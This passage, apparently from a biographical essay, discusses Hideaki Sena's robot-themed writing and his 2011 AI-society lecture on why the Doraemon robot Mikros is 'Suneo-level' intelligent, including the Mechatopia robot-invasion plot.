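The novel *Dekaruto no Misshitsu* ("Descartes's Locked Room") followed in 2005, and the name in its title recalls the question of whether a robot has a mind or only seems to. René Descartes argued in 1637 that even if a machine copied the human body perfectly, we could still tell it from a person in two ways. First, it could never arrange words so as to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. Second, although it might do some things better than we do, it would fail at others, because it would need a separate mechanism for each task, while we can use reason for all of them. Both are tests of behaviour,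 so we could only infer that a machine that passed them had a mind, as we do with other people. The locked room, a standard puzzle of detective fiction, is a fair image for a mind we can't see into, though it is only a guess from the title that Sena used it this way.

He then returned to nonfiction with books for two very different readerships. Keiso Shobo, an academic publisher, brought out his collected essays on robots in 2008. *ロボットとの付き合い方、おしえます。* (roughly, "How to Get Along with Robots") followed in October 2010. Librarians catalogue it as a children's book and shelve it under the same number as *Robot 21-seiki*. Its subject is coexistence, which the title presents as something people have to learn.

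### As clever as Suneo

The clearest example of Sena using a story to question a technical idea is his invited lecture at the 2011 annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, titled "Why Is Mikros Only as Intelligent as Suneo?" Mikros is a humanoid toy robot in *Nobita and the Steel Troops*, one of the long *Doraemon* adventures. It belongs to Suneo, a rich, boastful and rather sly schoolboy, and Doraemon gives it artificial intelligence. Sena had published a novel based on the comic that February, and a new film version came out that spring.

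Sena pointed out that Mikros receives "human-level intelligence" in the original comic but "Suneo-level intelligence" in the 1986 film. He thought this small difference mattered for anyone now writing serious fiction about AI, and used it to ask how useful the idea of human-level intelligence is.

The film's version, "Suneo-level", is partly a joke at Suneo's expense, but it is also a better specification than "human-level". "Human-level" could mean the level of the average adult, the best person at each task, or anyone who can get through an ordinary day. "Suneo-level" refers to one particular person, so one could set Mikros and Suneo the same homework and compare the results.

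Even then, equal marks would not make Suneo and Mikros alike. If Suneo scores 50 out of 100 in both arithmetic and talking his way out of trouble, while Mikros scores 100 in arithmetic and 0 in the other, their averages are the same, but Mikros would be useless in most of the situations Suneo gets into. A single level hides these strengths and weaknesses, which a person living with the machine would notice first.

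Sena listed the body and society among the lecture's themes, and Suneo helps explain why. Much of his cleverness is in managing other children, especially Gian, the neighbourhood bully, whom he flatters. He learned to do this because he is small and easy to hit, and has to face the same children again the next day. The skill would be mostly pointless in a toy robot like Mikros, because nobody would bully it in the same way. So a machine might need something like Suneo's body and his place among his friends to be fully as intelligent as he is. A critic could fairly answer that this standard is too strict, since a machine can be very capable without being like anyone.

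Sena's other question from the comic was whether one human being can design a utopian society for robots. In the story, a human scientist hoping to found a paradise makes the ancestors of the robots of the planet Mechatopia and gives them an urge to compete. Over thousands of years, that urge divides the robots into nobles and slaves. When they eventually free their slaves, they invade the Earth to enslave humans as replacements. Sena called this a hard theme, and posed the question in his abstract without answering it.

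The plot supports a pessimistic answer up to a point. The scientist meant well, but he could not foresee what his robots' descendants would do with the urge to compete that he gave them. The remedy, however, is to redesign the robots. Nobita's friend Shizuka travels back in time and persuades the scientist to replace that urge with concern for others. He collapses before he can finish, and Riruru, a robot girl whom the invaders had sent to Earth as a spy, completes the work, knowing that it will change history and that she will disappear.
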